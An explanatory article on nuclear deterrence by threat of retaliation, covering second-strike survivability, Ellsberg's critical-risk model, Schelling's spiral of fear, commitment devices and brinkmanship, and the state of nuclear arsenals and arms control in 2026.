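# Deterrence by threat of retaliation, and when a second-strike threat stays credible if one side has better technology

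## What deterrence by retaliation is

Deterrence by retaliation is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to punish the attacker afterwards. It differs from defence, which uses means such as border troops or missile interceptors to make the attack fail. A state that relies on retaliation may be unable to stop the attack, but it counts on the attacker to foresee the punishment and decide that the gain is not worth it. The idea is far older than nuclear weapons, but strategists worked out most of the theory in the 1950s and 1960s, while the United States and the Soviet Union were acquiring the means to destroy each other. Nuclear forces are still its main application.

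For most of history, an army usually had to beat the enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's cities, and the side that could do that could also protect its own people. Long-range bombers weakened this link between punishing an enemy and defending oneself, and nuclear missiles broke it. A state that cannot protect a single one of its cities can now still destroy the country that attacks it. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) explains that once each side can launch a devastating strike even after absorbing one, neither can physically protect itself, and both have to rely on dissuading the other. Scholars call this change the nuclear revolution. According to Avey's *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), the idea rests on the claim that military victory is impossible between two states with secure retaliatory forces. However, Powell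 stresses that the conflicts of interest remain, and the recent sceptics whom Avey reviews argue that nuclear-armed states still have strong reasons to compete.

### First strikes, second strikes and MAD

A first strike is a nuclear attack launched before the opponent has used nuclear weapons. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara pointed out in his speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967) that "first-strike capability" could mean merely the ability to attack first, which every nuclear power has, but that strategists normally use it to mean the ability to eliminate the victim's retaliatory force. "Disarming strike" is the clearer name for an attack with that aim.

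McNamara defined unacceptable damage as the destruction of the attacker as a viable society. According to the speech, 400 one-megaton weapons delivered on the Soviet Union would have destroyed over a third of its population and half of its industry, and American alert forces alone carried more than 2,200 weapons. These figures don't establish how much damage would have deterred Soviet leaders, which is harder to estimate.

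Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is the condition in which both sides have a second-strike capability. People also use the name for a policy of accepting that condition rather than trying to escape it. Two states can be in the condition without either adopting the policy. In a *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson, McNamara paired "Assured Destruction" with a second aim, "Damage Limiting," which meant using offensive and defensive means to reduce the harm an enemy could do. According to War on the Rocks' *Was There a Nuclear Revolution?*, American leaders went on to invest in technology that might reduce the damage from a nuclear war, including more accurate warheads that could hit enemy forces. So a state may live under MAD for decades while spending heavily to get out of it, which is why a technological lead matters.

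Many scholars point to a norm against nuclear use, often called the nuclear taboo, that might restrain nuclear-armed states in addition to the fear of retaliation. It is a widely shared expectation that no one will use these weapons, and it would make their use illegitimate even where there was no threat of retaliation. The taboo and the fear of retaliation would each lead to much the same peaceful record, so it is hard to credit either one with the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945.

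### Owning weapons and having weapons left

Deterrence by retaliation depends on the ability to strike back after being attacked, and a count of weapons before the attack is a poor measure of that ability. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter 1958), a RAND paper that reached a wide readership through *Foreign Affairs* in 1959, made this argument when many informed people thought that deterrence followed automatically once both sides had the bomb. One journalist had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be a folly. Wohlstetter replied that the example assumes the ten bombs would arrive. He estimated that if the ten bombers were at ten separate bases, in shelters strong enough to withstand anything outside the lip of the bomb crater, the chance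 of one surviving an attack of that size would be about one in a million.

Surviving is also only part of the job. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory system has to clear. It must

- operate stably in peacetime, at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms;
- survive the attack;
- make the decision to retaliate and communicate it;
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel;
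- penetrate the enemy's active defences, meaning fighters and missiles;
- destroy the target in spite of shelters, dispersal and evacuation.

A system that does well at one hurdle often does worse at another. Missile submarines hide well, but Wohlstetter expected them to have severe trouble receiving orders, since an enemy could jam long-distance signals or destroy the communication centres. Small missiles are easy to disperse but can carry fewer decoys to get past defences. Spreading bombers over more bases costs the defender more than it costs the attacker to target those bases. A missile costing sixteen million dollars might destroy a bomber squadron worth half a billion over five years, a ratio of about ten to one after allowing for missiles that fail or miss. Shelters make the last hurdle much harder to clear. Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people of an unsheltered city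 of 900,000, but the same city would take about 60 with good blast shelters, and possibly over a thousand with deep rock ones.

Let s be the chance that retaliation arrives. Because every step has to succeed, s can be no higher than the chance of getting past the weakest step, and having more missiles helps with some steps much more than others. If each of 100 missiles independently has a one-in-twenty chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is over 99%, though one may be far too few to do unacceptable damage. But if all 100 wait for an order from a single command post, and the attacker has an even chance of destroying that post in time, s cannot exceed 50%, even with another thousand missiles. An attacker with better technology can look for the weakest step.

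Wohlstetter feared that the United States might lack the power to deter "at critical junctures in the 1960's". By 1967 McNamara could list 1,000 missile launchers in underground silos, 656 more on 41 submarines, most of them hidden at sea, and about 600 bombers, 40 percent of them on high alert. He said that the Soviet Union had no first-strike capability and could not foreseeably get one, though a defence secretary has reasons to sound confident. His statement is consistent with Wohlstetter's claim that deterrence would take effort, since the Americans had by then made a very large one. The 1959 Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial *The Delicate Balance of Terror* agreed that what counts is the force left after an attack, and concluded that American strength had to be overwhelming. That does not follow, because a small force that an enemy cannot find may survive better than a large one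 parked in the open.

Deterrence also depends on what the attacker expects if it doesn't attack. Wohlstetter described deterrence as a matter of comparative risks, in which a state that expects disaster if it waits, perhaps because it fears being struck first, may find a surprise attack less risky. The critical risk is the state's estimated chance of being struck at which attacking becomes the smaller risk, and a simple decision model can calculate it.

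### Can and would

A threat is credible if the attacker believes that the defender can carry it out and would do so. McNamara made the same distinction, saying that a potential aggressor must believe the capability to be real and the will to use it unwavering. The six hurdles mostly concern whether the defender can retaliate. Whether it would is a separate problem, which better hardware does not obviously solve.

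Game theorists study the problem by backward induction, which means working out what the player with the last move would choose and then reasoning back to the first move. Slantchev (2014), in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, applies this method to a game with three moves. The challenger first chooses whether to escalate. If it does, the defender resists or gives in. If the defender resists, the challenger attacks or backs down. Each pair of numbers below gives the value of an ending, first to the challenger and then to the defender.

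| Ending | Weak challenger | Tough challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger leaves things alone | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Defender gives in | 10, −10 | 10, −10 |
| Defender resists, challenger backs down | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| Defender resists, challenger attacks | −12, −12 | −1, −15 |

At the last move, a weak challenger who has met resistance prefers backing down (−10) to attacking (−12). The defender knows this, so it resists and gets 10 rather than the −10 it would get by giving in. The challenger foresees this and never escalates, because escalating would give it −10 and not escalating gives it 0. A tough challenger would attack at the last move, because it prefers −1 to −10. The defender would then get −15 by resisting and −10 by giving in, so it gives in, and the challenger escalates and gets 10.

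Nash equilibrium, the older solution concept, requires only that neither side could gain by changing its own plan while the other's stays fixed. Both versions of the game have the same three Nash equilibria, and some of them depend on threats that nobody would carry out. This is possible because planning to "resist" does not lower a player's payoff if the player never has to do it. Reinhard Selten's refinement, subgame perfect equilibrium, requires each side's plan to be its best choice at every point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach. Backward induction finds the subgame perfect equilibrium in games like this one.

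Now suppose the first move is a disarming strike that spares the defender's cities and misses a handful of its missiles. The defender can fire those missiles at the attacker's cities or hold back. If it fires, the attacker can destroy the defender's cities with weapons it kept in reserve. Say the defender values losing its forces at −10 and losing both its forces and its cities at −100. If it expects the attacker to reply, it holds its fire. The attacker foresees this and strikes. The threat fails even though the defender could retaliate and all its surviving missiles might have got through.

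Brams and Kilgour similarly argue in *Optimal Deterrence* that the side under attack seems better off suffering some destruction than ensuring its own doom by retaliating. Zagare (2023) goes further and argues that the classical theory is inconsistent, because it needs players to be rational when they are being deterred and irrational when they are deterring someone else. Bernard Brodie, one of the theory's founders, had accepted something close to this in 1959, when he wrote that the enemy must expect the victim to be "vindictive and irrational".

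The argument is strong given its assumptions, but two of them look doubtful. The first is that the attacker will reply at the last move. If the attacker would gain nothing by replying once its own cities are gone, its threat to reply is as empty as the defender's. The defender then has much less reason to hold back, though no positive reason to fire unless it values revenge. The second is that each side knows exactly what the other wants. A real attacker has to guess at the state of mind of leaders who have just lost part of their country, and even a modest chance that they would fire may be enough to deter it. Theorists have built on points like these to propose several ways of making a threat to retaliate believable, including giving up control in advance and deliberately leaving something to chance.

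Technology affects both parts of credibility. Better sensors, more accurate warheads and missile defences lower s directly. They also leave the defender with fewer missiles to fire and the attacker with a larger reserve, which makes retaliation a worse choice for the defender when it has to decide.

### Arsenals and treaties in late 2026

Nine states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026, according to *World nuclear forces*, the annual survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were deployed with operational forces, including 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated), published by the Federation of American Scientists, gives a breakdown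 by country.

| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, with retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |

(Kristensen and colleagues print a zero for India's deployed warheads, but their stockpile and reserve figures for India differ by 12, and the world total only adds up if those 12 are deployed.)

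These are estimates, some of them rough, and they are getting harder to make. Britain stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile in 2021, Russia and the United States stopped exchanging public data on deployed warheads in 2023, and France announced in early 2026 that it would stop disclosing its numbers too. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old weapons. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, by the count in Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). By Wohlstetter's reasoning, the table is also of little help in judging who could strike second. China keeps most of its warheads in central storage, which could make them very safe or very exposed, depending on what an attacker knows about the sites.

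No treaty now limits the arsenals of the United States and Russia, the two largest. New START, which had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads under its own counting rules, expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein, in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), noted that the two countries had no bilateral limit for the first time in decades, and mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that there was almost no dialogue when the six months ended. President Trump had turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the central limits, and his administration called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. Kimball of the Arms Control Association wrote in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that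 negotiations had not begun in either form by December.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to the Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). SIPRI links growing secrecy partly to the decay of agreements like New START, which had required each side to reveal part of its arsenal to the other. For second-strike forces, losing this information may matter as much as losing the limits.

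### Kinds of evidence

Nobody has ever carried out a nuclear second strike, so all the evidence on when the threat holds is indirect. Formal models are used to work out the conditions under which it would hold. They address when a frightened state would rather strike than wait, how anyone could believe a suicidal threat, how hidden forces affect bluffing, and how long a threat lasts against a rival whose technology keeps improving. Philosophers have asked whether a rational agent could carry out the threat, or even sincerely intend to. Survivability calculations estimate how many weapons would survive a given attack, and engineering studies examine whether an attacker could find the hidden ones or block them in flight. Archives and recent wars provide evidence of what leaders believed about each other's forces and whether those beliefs changed what they did. Crisis statistics bear on whether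 the side with the larger arsenal tends to get its way. In experiments and war games, people decide whether to retaliate knowing that no one will die, so it is unclear how much their choices can reveal about leaders who would know that people would die.

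## A decision model of striking first or waiting

The simplest formal model of deterrence, from Daniel Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), reduces a nuclear attack to one leader's choice between striking now and waiting. Ellsberg, an economist at the RAND Corporation, wanted to formalise part of his RAND colleague Wohlstetter's argument. He called the model at most "a machine for asking useful questions". He also complained that officials who rejected such models as too simplistic then relied on cruder ones they had never spelled out.

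### The critical risk

Ellsberg gave the possible attacker three payoffs: v11 for no all-out war, v21 for striking first (including any retaliation that follows), and v12 for being struck first. The payoffs must measure how strongly a leader prefers one outcome to another, because the leader uses them to weigh gambles. The letter q stands for the leader's estimate of the chance that the opponent will strike if the leader waits.

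| Leader's choice | Opponent is not going to strike | Opponent is going to strike |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | v11 | v12 |
| Strike | v21 | v21 |

On average, waiting is worth (1 − q)v11 + q·v12, and striking is worth v21. The leader prefers to wait as long as

(1 − q)v11 + q·v12 > v21

which rearranges to

v11 − v21 > q(v11 − v12).

The two sides are equal when q reaches the critical risk, q*:

q* = (v11 − v21) / (v11 − v12)

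The top of the fraction is how much worse striking first is for the leader than peace, and the bottom is how much worse being struck is than peace. If striking first would be a tenth as bad as being struck, the leader should strike once they think the chance of attack is above 10 percent.

The critical risk depends on survivability through v21. Set v11 at 0 and v12 at −L, where L is the loss from being struck first. A first strike brings the gain W if no retaliation arrives and the loss D if it does, so v21 = (1 − s)W − sD, where s is again the chance that retaliation arrives. In this model s is simply a given number. The critical risk becomes

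q* = (sD − (1 − s)W) / L

and the chance of retaliation needed to deter is (W + qL) / (W + D).

Suppose that W is 10 and that D and L are both 1,000, so that a nuclear attack is a hundred times as bad as a successful disarming strike is good. A leader who sees no chance of being struck first (q = 0) is deterred if s is above 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. If the leader sees a 20 percent chance of being struck first, s must be above 210/1,010, or about 21 percent. The critical risk for different values of s is as follows.

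| Chance that retaliation arrives (s) | Value of striking first (v21) | Critical risk (q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.1 | about 0% |
| 5% | −40.5 | 4% |
| 21% | −202 | 20% |
| 50% | −495 | 50% |
| 95% | −949.5 | 95% |

So the same force can look ample in calm times and inadequate in a crisis. People who think a few bombs are enough are usually thinking of the q = 0 case. Greed matters less than fear in this model, since making the prize ten times as large (W = 100) raises the s needed to deter a frightened leader only from 21 to 27 percent.

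Deterrence also weakens when the status quo is bad. If a state is losing a conventional war and v11 falls to −100, the s needed with no fear of attack rises from 1 percent to 11 percent. Ellsberg therefore recommended looking at the gap between the value of waiting and the value of striking, as well as at which is larger. With q at 20 percent, waiting is worth −200. The gap is 295 when s is 50 percent but only about 43 when s is 25 percent, so a much smaller shock could lead to war in the second case. He also expected a larger gap to make leaders more careful about accidents and false alarms.

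### How fear feeds on fear

So far q has been a fixed number, but in a crisis each side's fear depends on what it thinks the other side fears. The economist Thomas Schelling examined this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). He imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is, so either may fire in self-defence.

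The worry was topical. According to Wilson's *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019), the US Air Force began keeping up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert in October 1957, with a procedure for calling them back after a false alarm. The following April, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wondered whether the Soviets might mistake such a flight for a real attack and launch their own.

Schelling first tried to produce the spiral with two rational players. Each got 1 if neither attacked, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attacked at once. Each player also had some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or error, and both knew these chances. With a 20 percent chance on each side, waiting was worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both waited. With 80 percent chances, waiting was worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attacked. The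 threshold was 50 percent, and above it war was certain. Below it, both players could see that the original risk wasn't enough to make either of them attack in self-defence, so fear of the other side's fear added nothing to that risk. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, later identified four general conditions under which crises are completely stable even though striking first has advantages.

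For the same payoffs, Ellsberg's formula would put the threshold at 33 percent, because it gives a leader who strikes v21 whatever the opponent is doing. Schelling assumed that a strike is worth less if the opponent is also attacking. If simultaneous strikes in the earlier example have a value halfway between striking first and being struck first, the critical risk rises from 50 to 66 percent when s is 50 percent, and from 4 to 8 percent when s is 5 percent. Ellsberg's version therefore exaggerates the danger somewhat, but a leader facing a vulnerable opponent would still have reason to strike even when the risk of being attacked is low.

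Schelling did get a spiral once he added warning systems to the model. A warning system can miss a bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and with a fixed budget, reducing one error increases the other. A state that grows more afraid will sensibly accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so the other side does the same with its own system.

Whether the process settles depends on how strongly each side reacts. If each side starts with a 3 percent chance of attacking by mistake and adds half of the chance it sees of the other side attacking, both chances settle at 6 percent. If each side adds nine-tenths instead, they settle at 30 percent, and if each adds the whole amount, they never settle. A leader whose critical risk is 50 percent can tolerate a 6 percent risk, but one whose critical risk is 4 percent cannot.

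Wilson points out that the players in this second model never anticipate each other. Each keeps adjusting as if the other's settings will stay fixed, much like the variables in the national income models Schelling had built as a young economist. This is a fair criticism of the idea that stability follows from the logic of rational choice. However, Schelling also considered players who must choose once without seeing each other's settings, and found that the same resting point could be a solution in that case.

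Both sides would be better off with less sensitive systems, but an agreement would be hard to enforce because it would cover things like how long a commander will wait to be sure. Schelling thought they might do better to change the hardware, with the richer side perhaps paying to improve the other's warning system. A state could even gain by visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise.

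A technological lead makes this worse. Suppose a state has cut its rival's chance of retaliating to 5 percent, while its own forces could retaliate with 95 percent certainty. Its critical risk is 4 percent and its rival's is 95 percent, so the stronger state has more reason to strike out of fear. The weaker state gains almost nothing by going first, but it may be tempted to adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before it lands. This can prevent an attack or provoke one, depending on whether the stronger state believes the system works. Suppose launch on warning raises s to 50 percent and adds a 5 percent chance of a mistaken launch during a crisis. If the stronger state believes that the system works, its critical risk rises to 50 percent and it waits, although both states now run a 5 percent risk of accidental war. If it believes that it can still destroy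 the missiles before they leave, s stays at 5 percent, and the added 5 percent chance of being attacked by mistake exceeds its critical risk of 4 percent.

### Missiles that threaten but don't survive

Ellsberg applied his model to a proposal to put American intermediate-range missiles in Europe. The missiles would be slow to launch and kept at fixed, unprotected sites. The usual argument for them was that more missiles would make an attack worse for the Soviet Union. Ellsberg agreed, but thought the effect would be slight, since accurate Soviet missiles and bombers could destroy most of them without warning.

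The missiles would have a larger effect if the United States fired first. They would do a lot of damage, so being struck first would become much worse for the Soviet Union. In the model, s hardly changes but L rises. If s goes from 50 to 51 percent while L goes from 1,000 to 1,500, the Soviet critical risk falls from 50 to 34 percent. Soviet leaders would also know that the missiles made a first strike more attractive to Americans, so q might rise as well.

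Ellsberg preferred weapons that could survive an attack but would add little to a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, hardened or mobile missiles on land, and bombers kept in the air. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (1988), Kent, DeValk and Thaler compared how badly the United States and the Soviet Union would fare, with the forces they then had, by striking first or by waiting. They found no undue instability, but warned that cutting only the number of weapons might create it, because the type and basing of the forces mattered more than their size.

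One argument for the vulnerable missiles comes from Ellsberg's colleague Herman Kahn, who argued that the Soviet Union would be less likely to risk provocations short of all-out war if the United States had a good first-strike option. Ellsberg disagreed but left out his reasons for lack of space. Deterring such provocations does conflict with keeping the nuclear balance stable. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, argues that defending West Berlin and other distant allies was much harder for the United States if it simply accepted mutual vulnerability. The model can help show how much such a first-strike option reduces stability, but it can account for provocations short of a nuclear attack only through v11.

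### Where the assumptions are weak

The model assumes a single calculating decision-maker. Ellsberg himself pointed out that an attack might still come when the formula favours waiting, because the other side might act impulsively or coordinate badly, or subordinates might act without authority. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989), also at RAND, wrote short stories that led plausibly to a nuclear first strike, checked them against research on human error, and sorted the reasoning into a tree of possible paths. Most of the paths involved "desperation and fatalism rather than calculation". The recurring dangerous ideas were that total war is inevitable and imminent, that the enemy will almost certainly go first, and that going second would be much worse.

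These correspond to a high q and a high L, so Ellsberg's variables still seem to be roughly the right ones. But frightened people may fix on extreme values. Davis expected leaders in a crisis to give too much weight to the worst case, or to the best case when they are desperate. Staff who check facts and offer a range of advice would help, but delegating launch authority to commanders with poorer information would not. Davis conceded that nobody can validate such models empirically, so the tree is more useful for showing how a first strike could happen than for estimating how likely one is.

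Groups also behave differently from individuals. Schelling noticed that if a government decides by vote and its members have different thresholds for fear, the chance of a majority for attack can rise smoothly with the danger. This brings back the spiral that his two rational players avoided. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models a coalition that votes on whether to strike back. No such coalition exists, since NATO has no jointly owned nuclear force, but a European one is conceivable. If three members each had an independent 90 percent chance of voting to retaliate, a unanimity rule would limit s to 73 percent even if every missile survived.

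**Known payoffs.** The numbers 10 and 1,000 are illustrations, and Ellsberg described his Soviet payoffs as American estimates that nobody held with perfect confidence. History suggests which payoffs to worry about. Gavin argues that surprise attacks unconnected to a political dispute are extremely rare, and that there is little evidence that accidents or military pressures have been the main causes of modern wars. Pearl Harbor had shaped American fears of such an attack, but it followed demands that Japan abandon its gains in Southeast Asia and holdings in China, and all sides understood that these demands made war very likely. In Ellsberg's terms, Japan's v11 had fallen sharply and its q was high.

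This is good evidence that politics usually matters more than the temptation to strike first, but it is weaker for nuclear crises, because no leader before the missile age had only minutes to decide.

The model keeps D, the loss from retaliation, finite. If D were infinite, any chance of retaliation would outweigh any finite gain. But L, the loss from being struck first, would presumably be infinite too, and the model cannot compare two infinite losses. With D and L both at a million and W still at 10, the s needed to deter a leader with no fear of attack falls from 1 percent to 0.001 percent, but a leader who sees a 20 percent chance of attack still requires 20 percent. As D and L grow together, the condition for deterrence approaches s being greater than q, the perceived chance of attack. More destructive weapons therefore strengthen deterrence when leaders have little fear of attack, but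 add almost nothing when they think an attack is likely.

The size of D relative to L also matters. A damaged force firing at a country with missile defences and a warned population will probably do less harm than an undisturbed first strike. If D is 500 and L is 1,000, a leader who sees a 20 percent chance of being attacked is deterred only if s is at least 41 percent. If D is 100, even certain retaliation won't deter that leader. Better technology can therefore undermine the threat by reducing the damage from retaliation as well as the chance that any missile arrives. The defender might instead try to make D larger than L, an idea Ellsberg took from Kahn, by threatening annihilation if struck first and planning to spare cities if war began in any other way. With D at 1,000, L at 500 and s at 50 percent, the critical risk is 99 percent, provided that the other side believes the defender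 would spare its cities.

The example assumes one opponent, but Powell (2009), in *Stability and the lack of control*, extended the analysis of crisis stability to any number of nuclear powers. With M powers, a crisis is completely stable if the likelihood of war needed to justify a first strike is above (M − 1)/M. If we treat that threshold as a critical risk, the example would require an s of about 67 percent with three powers and 89 percent with nine. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it doesn't mean that war will follow.

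More nuclear powers also make more coalitions possible. In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a paper for the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) claims that any two of three equal nuclear powers could together gain first-strike superiority over the third, so mutual vulnerability no longer applies. Two attackers would have more warheads to aim at silos and airfields, but extra warheads do little against submarines that neither attacker can find. The claim therefore depends on how the third power bases its forces.

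A third power could also start a war without joining it. Schelling mentioned that a mischievous state might carry out an attack that was hard to trace, leaving two others to blame each other. Even a well-behaved third power makes it harder for two rivals to relax their warning systems, since each has to stay alert for an attack from elsewhere. He compared the rivals to two armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building, each ready to shoot a burglar and so quite likely to shoot the other.

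## Game models of how a suicidal threat can be believed

Ellsberg's decision model takes s, the chance that retaliation arrives, as given. But s depends partly on whether the victim's leaders would choose to fire, and when both sides have a second-strike capability, firing invites their own country's destruction. Powell asks how a state can credibly threaten an action that would lead to its own destruction, and why the threats don't cancel out when both sides can make them.

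Backward induction suggests that a suicidal threat is hard to believe, especially when the stake is small. Suppose a leader values an ally at 50 and the survival of their own country at 1,000. If an enemy overruns the ally, a leader who responds with a nuclear attack would lose 1,000 to avenge a loss of 50, so the enemy has little reason to expect one. If the enemy destroys the leader's own cities, the leader has so little left to lose that even a mild wish for revenge could be enough to make them fire. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, argued in 1969 that a decision that brought even one bomb down on one city would be a "catastrophic blunder". Yet US deterrence relied on the Soviet Union believing that Americans who thought this way would fight a nuclear war over West Berlin.

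A threat may deter even if the attacker doubts it would be carried out. If the attacker sees a 5 percent chance that the victim's leaders would fire, and a 90 percent chance that enough missiles would survive, then s, the chance of effective retaliation, is 4.5 percent. In the earlier example, that is enough to deter a calm attacker, but far below the 21 percent needed to deter one who sees a 20 percent chance of being struck first.

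### Ellsberg's blackmailer

Ellsberg's 1959 lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) describes a game in which the victim of a threat can comply or resist, and the threatener can then accept the result or punish. The victim may comply without being sure that the punishment would follow. The Daily Beast's *The GOP Masters of the Credible Threat* retells his example of a bank robber who threatens to blow up both himself and the teller. The teller hands over some cash, the robber sees more and demands it, and the teller refuses. If the teller rates losing the first pile at −10 and dying at −1,000, it makes sense to comply when the teller thinks the chance of an explosion is above 1 percent. If losing all the money is −50, the threshold is 5 percent. A teller who puts the chance at 3 percent will give in to the first demand and resist the second.

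Ellsberg listed four ways to make the threat more plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he will lose if he backs down, make the victim unsure what it would be rational for him to do, or appear to be irrational. (Ellsberg added that one could also really be irrational, as with Hitler.)

Forfeits seem too small to make a nuclear threat believable. A leader might stake their reputation on defending an ally. But if war is a loss of 1,000 and losing the ally is a loss of 50, war is the better choice only if the forfeit is more than 950, and few leaders value their reputation almost as much as their country.

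*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) describes President Nixon's attempt to appear irrational. Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think that he "might do anything to stop the war", and in October 1969 he sent eighteen nuclear-armed bombers to loiter near Soviet airspace. It didn't work. A North Vietnamese official later explained that his side could see American troops leaving, which meant that Nixon's ability to punish them was shrinking. A more convincing act might have failed too, because a madman may carry out the punishment whether or not the victim complies, which leaves the victim with no reason to comply.

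### Commitment devices

A commitment device makes it hard or impossible to back out of a threat. Schelling was interested in such moves well before he wrote about nuclear crises. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he treated wage negotiations, the threat of massive retaliation and taking the right of way from a taxi as the same kind of problem.

Slantchev works through the case of a general who burns the bridge behind his own army. Two sides can each escalate or hold back. If only one escalates, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If neither does, both get 0, and if both do, both get −5. When each must choose without seeing what the other has done, one equilibrium is for each to escalate 20 percent of the time. This gives a 4 percent chance that both escalate and an average payoff of −0.2 for each side. Now suppose one side can first make it impossible for itself to hold back, and the other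 sees it do so. The other side will get −5 if it escalates and −1 if it doesn't, so it holds back, and the side that burned its bridge gets 1.

The move has to be visible, irreversible and first. If both sides burn their bridges before either notices what the other has done, both get −5. Burning the opponent's bridges is also unwise. Slantchev's example is the Trojans in the *Iliad*, who kept trying to burn the ships the Greeks could have gone home in.

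Automated retaliation is the most extreme way to make a suicidal threat believable. The system launches, or passes launch authority down, without a new decision by national leaders, so they have no later chance to give in. The Soviet Union came closest to building one, called Perimeter. Khrushchev had earlier claimed that Soviet rockets would fly automatically if fighting broke out over Berlin, but a leader can say this whether or not it is true.

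Like launch on warning, the device could start a war over a false alarm. If it protects an ally worth 50 and a nuclear war is a loss of 1,000, it is worth having only if the chance that it starts a war by mistake is below 5 percent, even if the ally would certainly be lost without it. A state might accept a higher chance of error to protect its own territory. This is one reason to expect that automation, if used at all, will be used in forces that fear a disarming strike.

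A less drastic option is to delegate the decision to someone who would be less tempted to hold back. France considered giving the military control of its nuclear weapons, and there were serious proposals to give West Germany direct control over NATO nuclear weapons, on the theory that Germans would be readier than Americans to use them against an invasion of Germany. But an opponent may not believe that a president has given up control.

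American troops in Europe were another kind of commitment device. They could not have defeated the Red Army, but an invasion would have killed so many of them that the United States could hardly have stayed out of the war. They also helped against what Slantchev calls salami tactics, in which an opponent takes steps that are each too small to justify the threatened response. With American soldiers in the way, the Soviet Union would have had to attack with a force too large to mistake for a border incident.

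A state can also leave the opponent to make the decision that would lead to war. In Slantchev's simplified version of the Cuban missile crisis, an American air strike would have forced the Soviet Union to choose between fighting and humiliation. A naval blockade gave Soviet ships the option of stopping, which they would take if they expected the Americans to fight a ship that didn't.

### Limited strikes and shared risk

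A state can also threaten limited retaliation, in which it destroys one or a few targets and holds back the rest of its force as a reason for the other side to stop. If the stake is worth 50 to the state, the threat is believable when the state would lose 20 from the opponent's likely reply, but not when it would lose 1,000. Kennedy's instructions to the NATO commander in October 1961 included "selective nuclear attacks" meant mainly to show the will to use nuclear weapons, but he conceded that such steps might bring on an all-out attack.

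Limited retaliation received much less attention than Schelling's strategy, although Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation* (1989) analyzed it. It partly solves the problem of a disarming strike that spares the defender's cities. A defender with five missiles left can fire one at a military base and keep four to deter attacks on its cities, instead of having to choose between firing them all and surrendering. The attacker can keep up this exchange for many more rounds, though, so its advantage in forces still matters.

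Schelling's solution was the threat that leaves something to chance. He imagined two mountaineers tied together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can step closer to the edge, where the ground is loose, and the one who can bear the danger for longer gets his way. In nuclear brinkmanship, states take steps that raise the risk of events getting out of control, such as alerting forces or fighting a limited war. In *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship*, Powell (2009) explains that the state threatens only to create some risk of disaster, not to cause it on purpose, and that this threat can be credible if the stakes are high enough.

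Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of nuclear attack that it would run in order to win. Measure everything from the outcome of backing down. The stake is how much better winning is than backing down, and the cost of war is how much worse a nuclear war is. A state that runs a risk r, and wins if it survives, does better than by backing down as long as

(1 − r) × stake > r × cost of war

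so that

maximum risk = stake / (stake + cost of war).

Suppose two states, North and South, are in a dispute over an island. North's stake is 50 and its cost of war is 950, so it will accept at most a 5 percent risk of war. South's stake is 10 and its cost of war is 990, so it will accept at most 1 percent. If both know this, South gives way at once, because pushing to 1 percent would risk war without winning the island. Powell points out that the states don't need to know the exact figures. If they agree about who has more resolve, there is no crisis.

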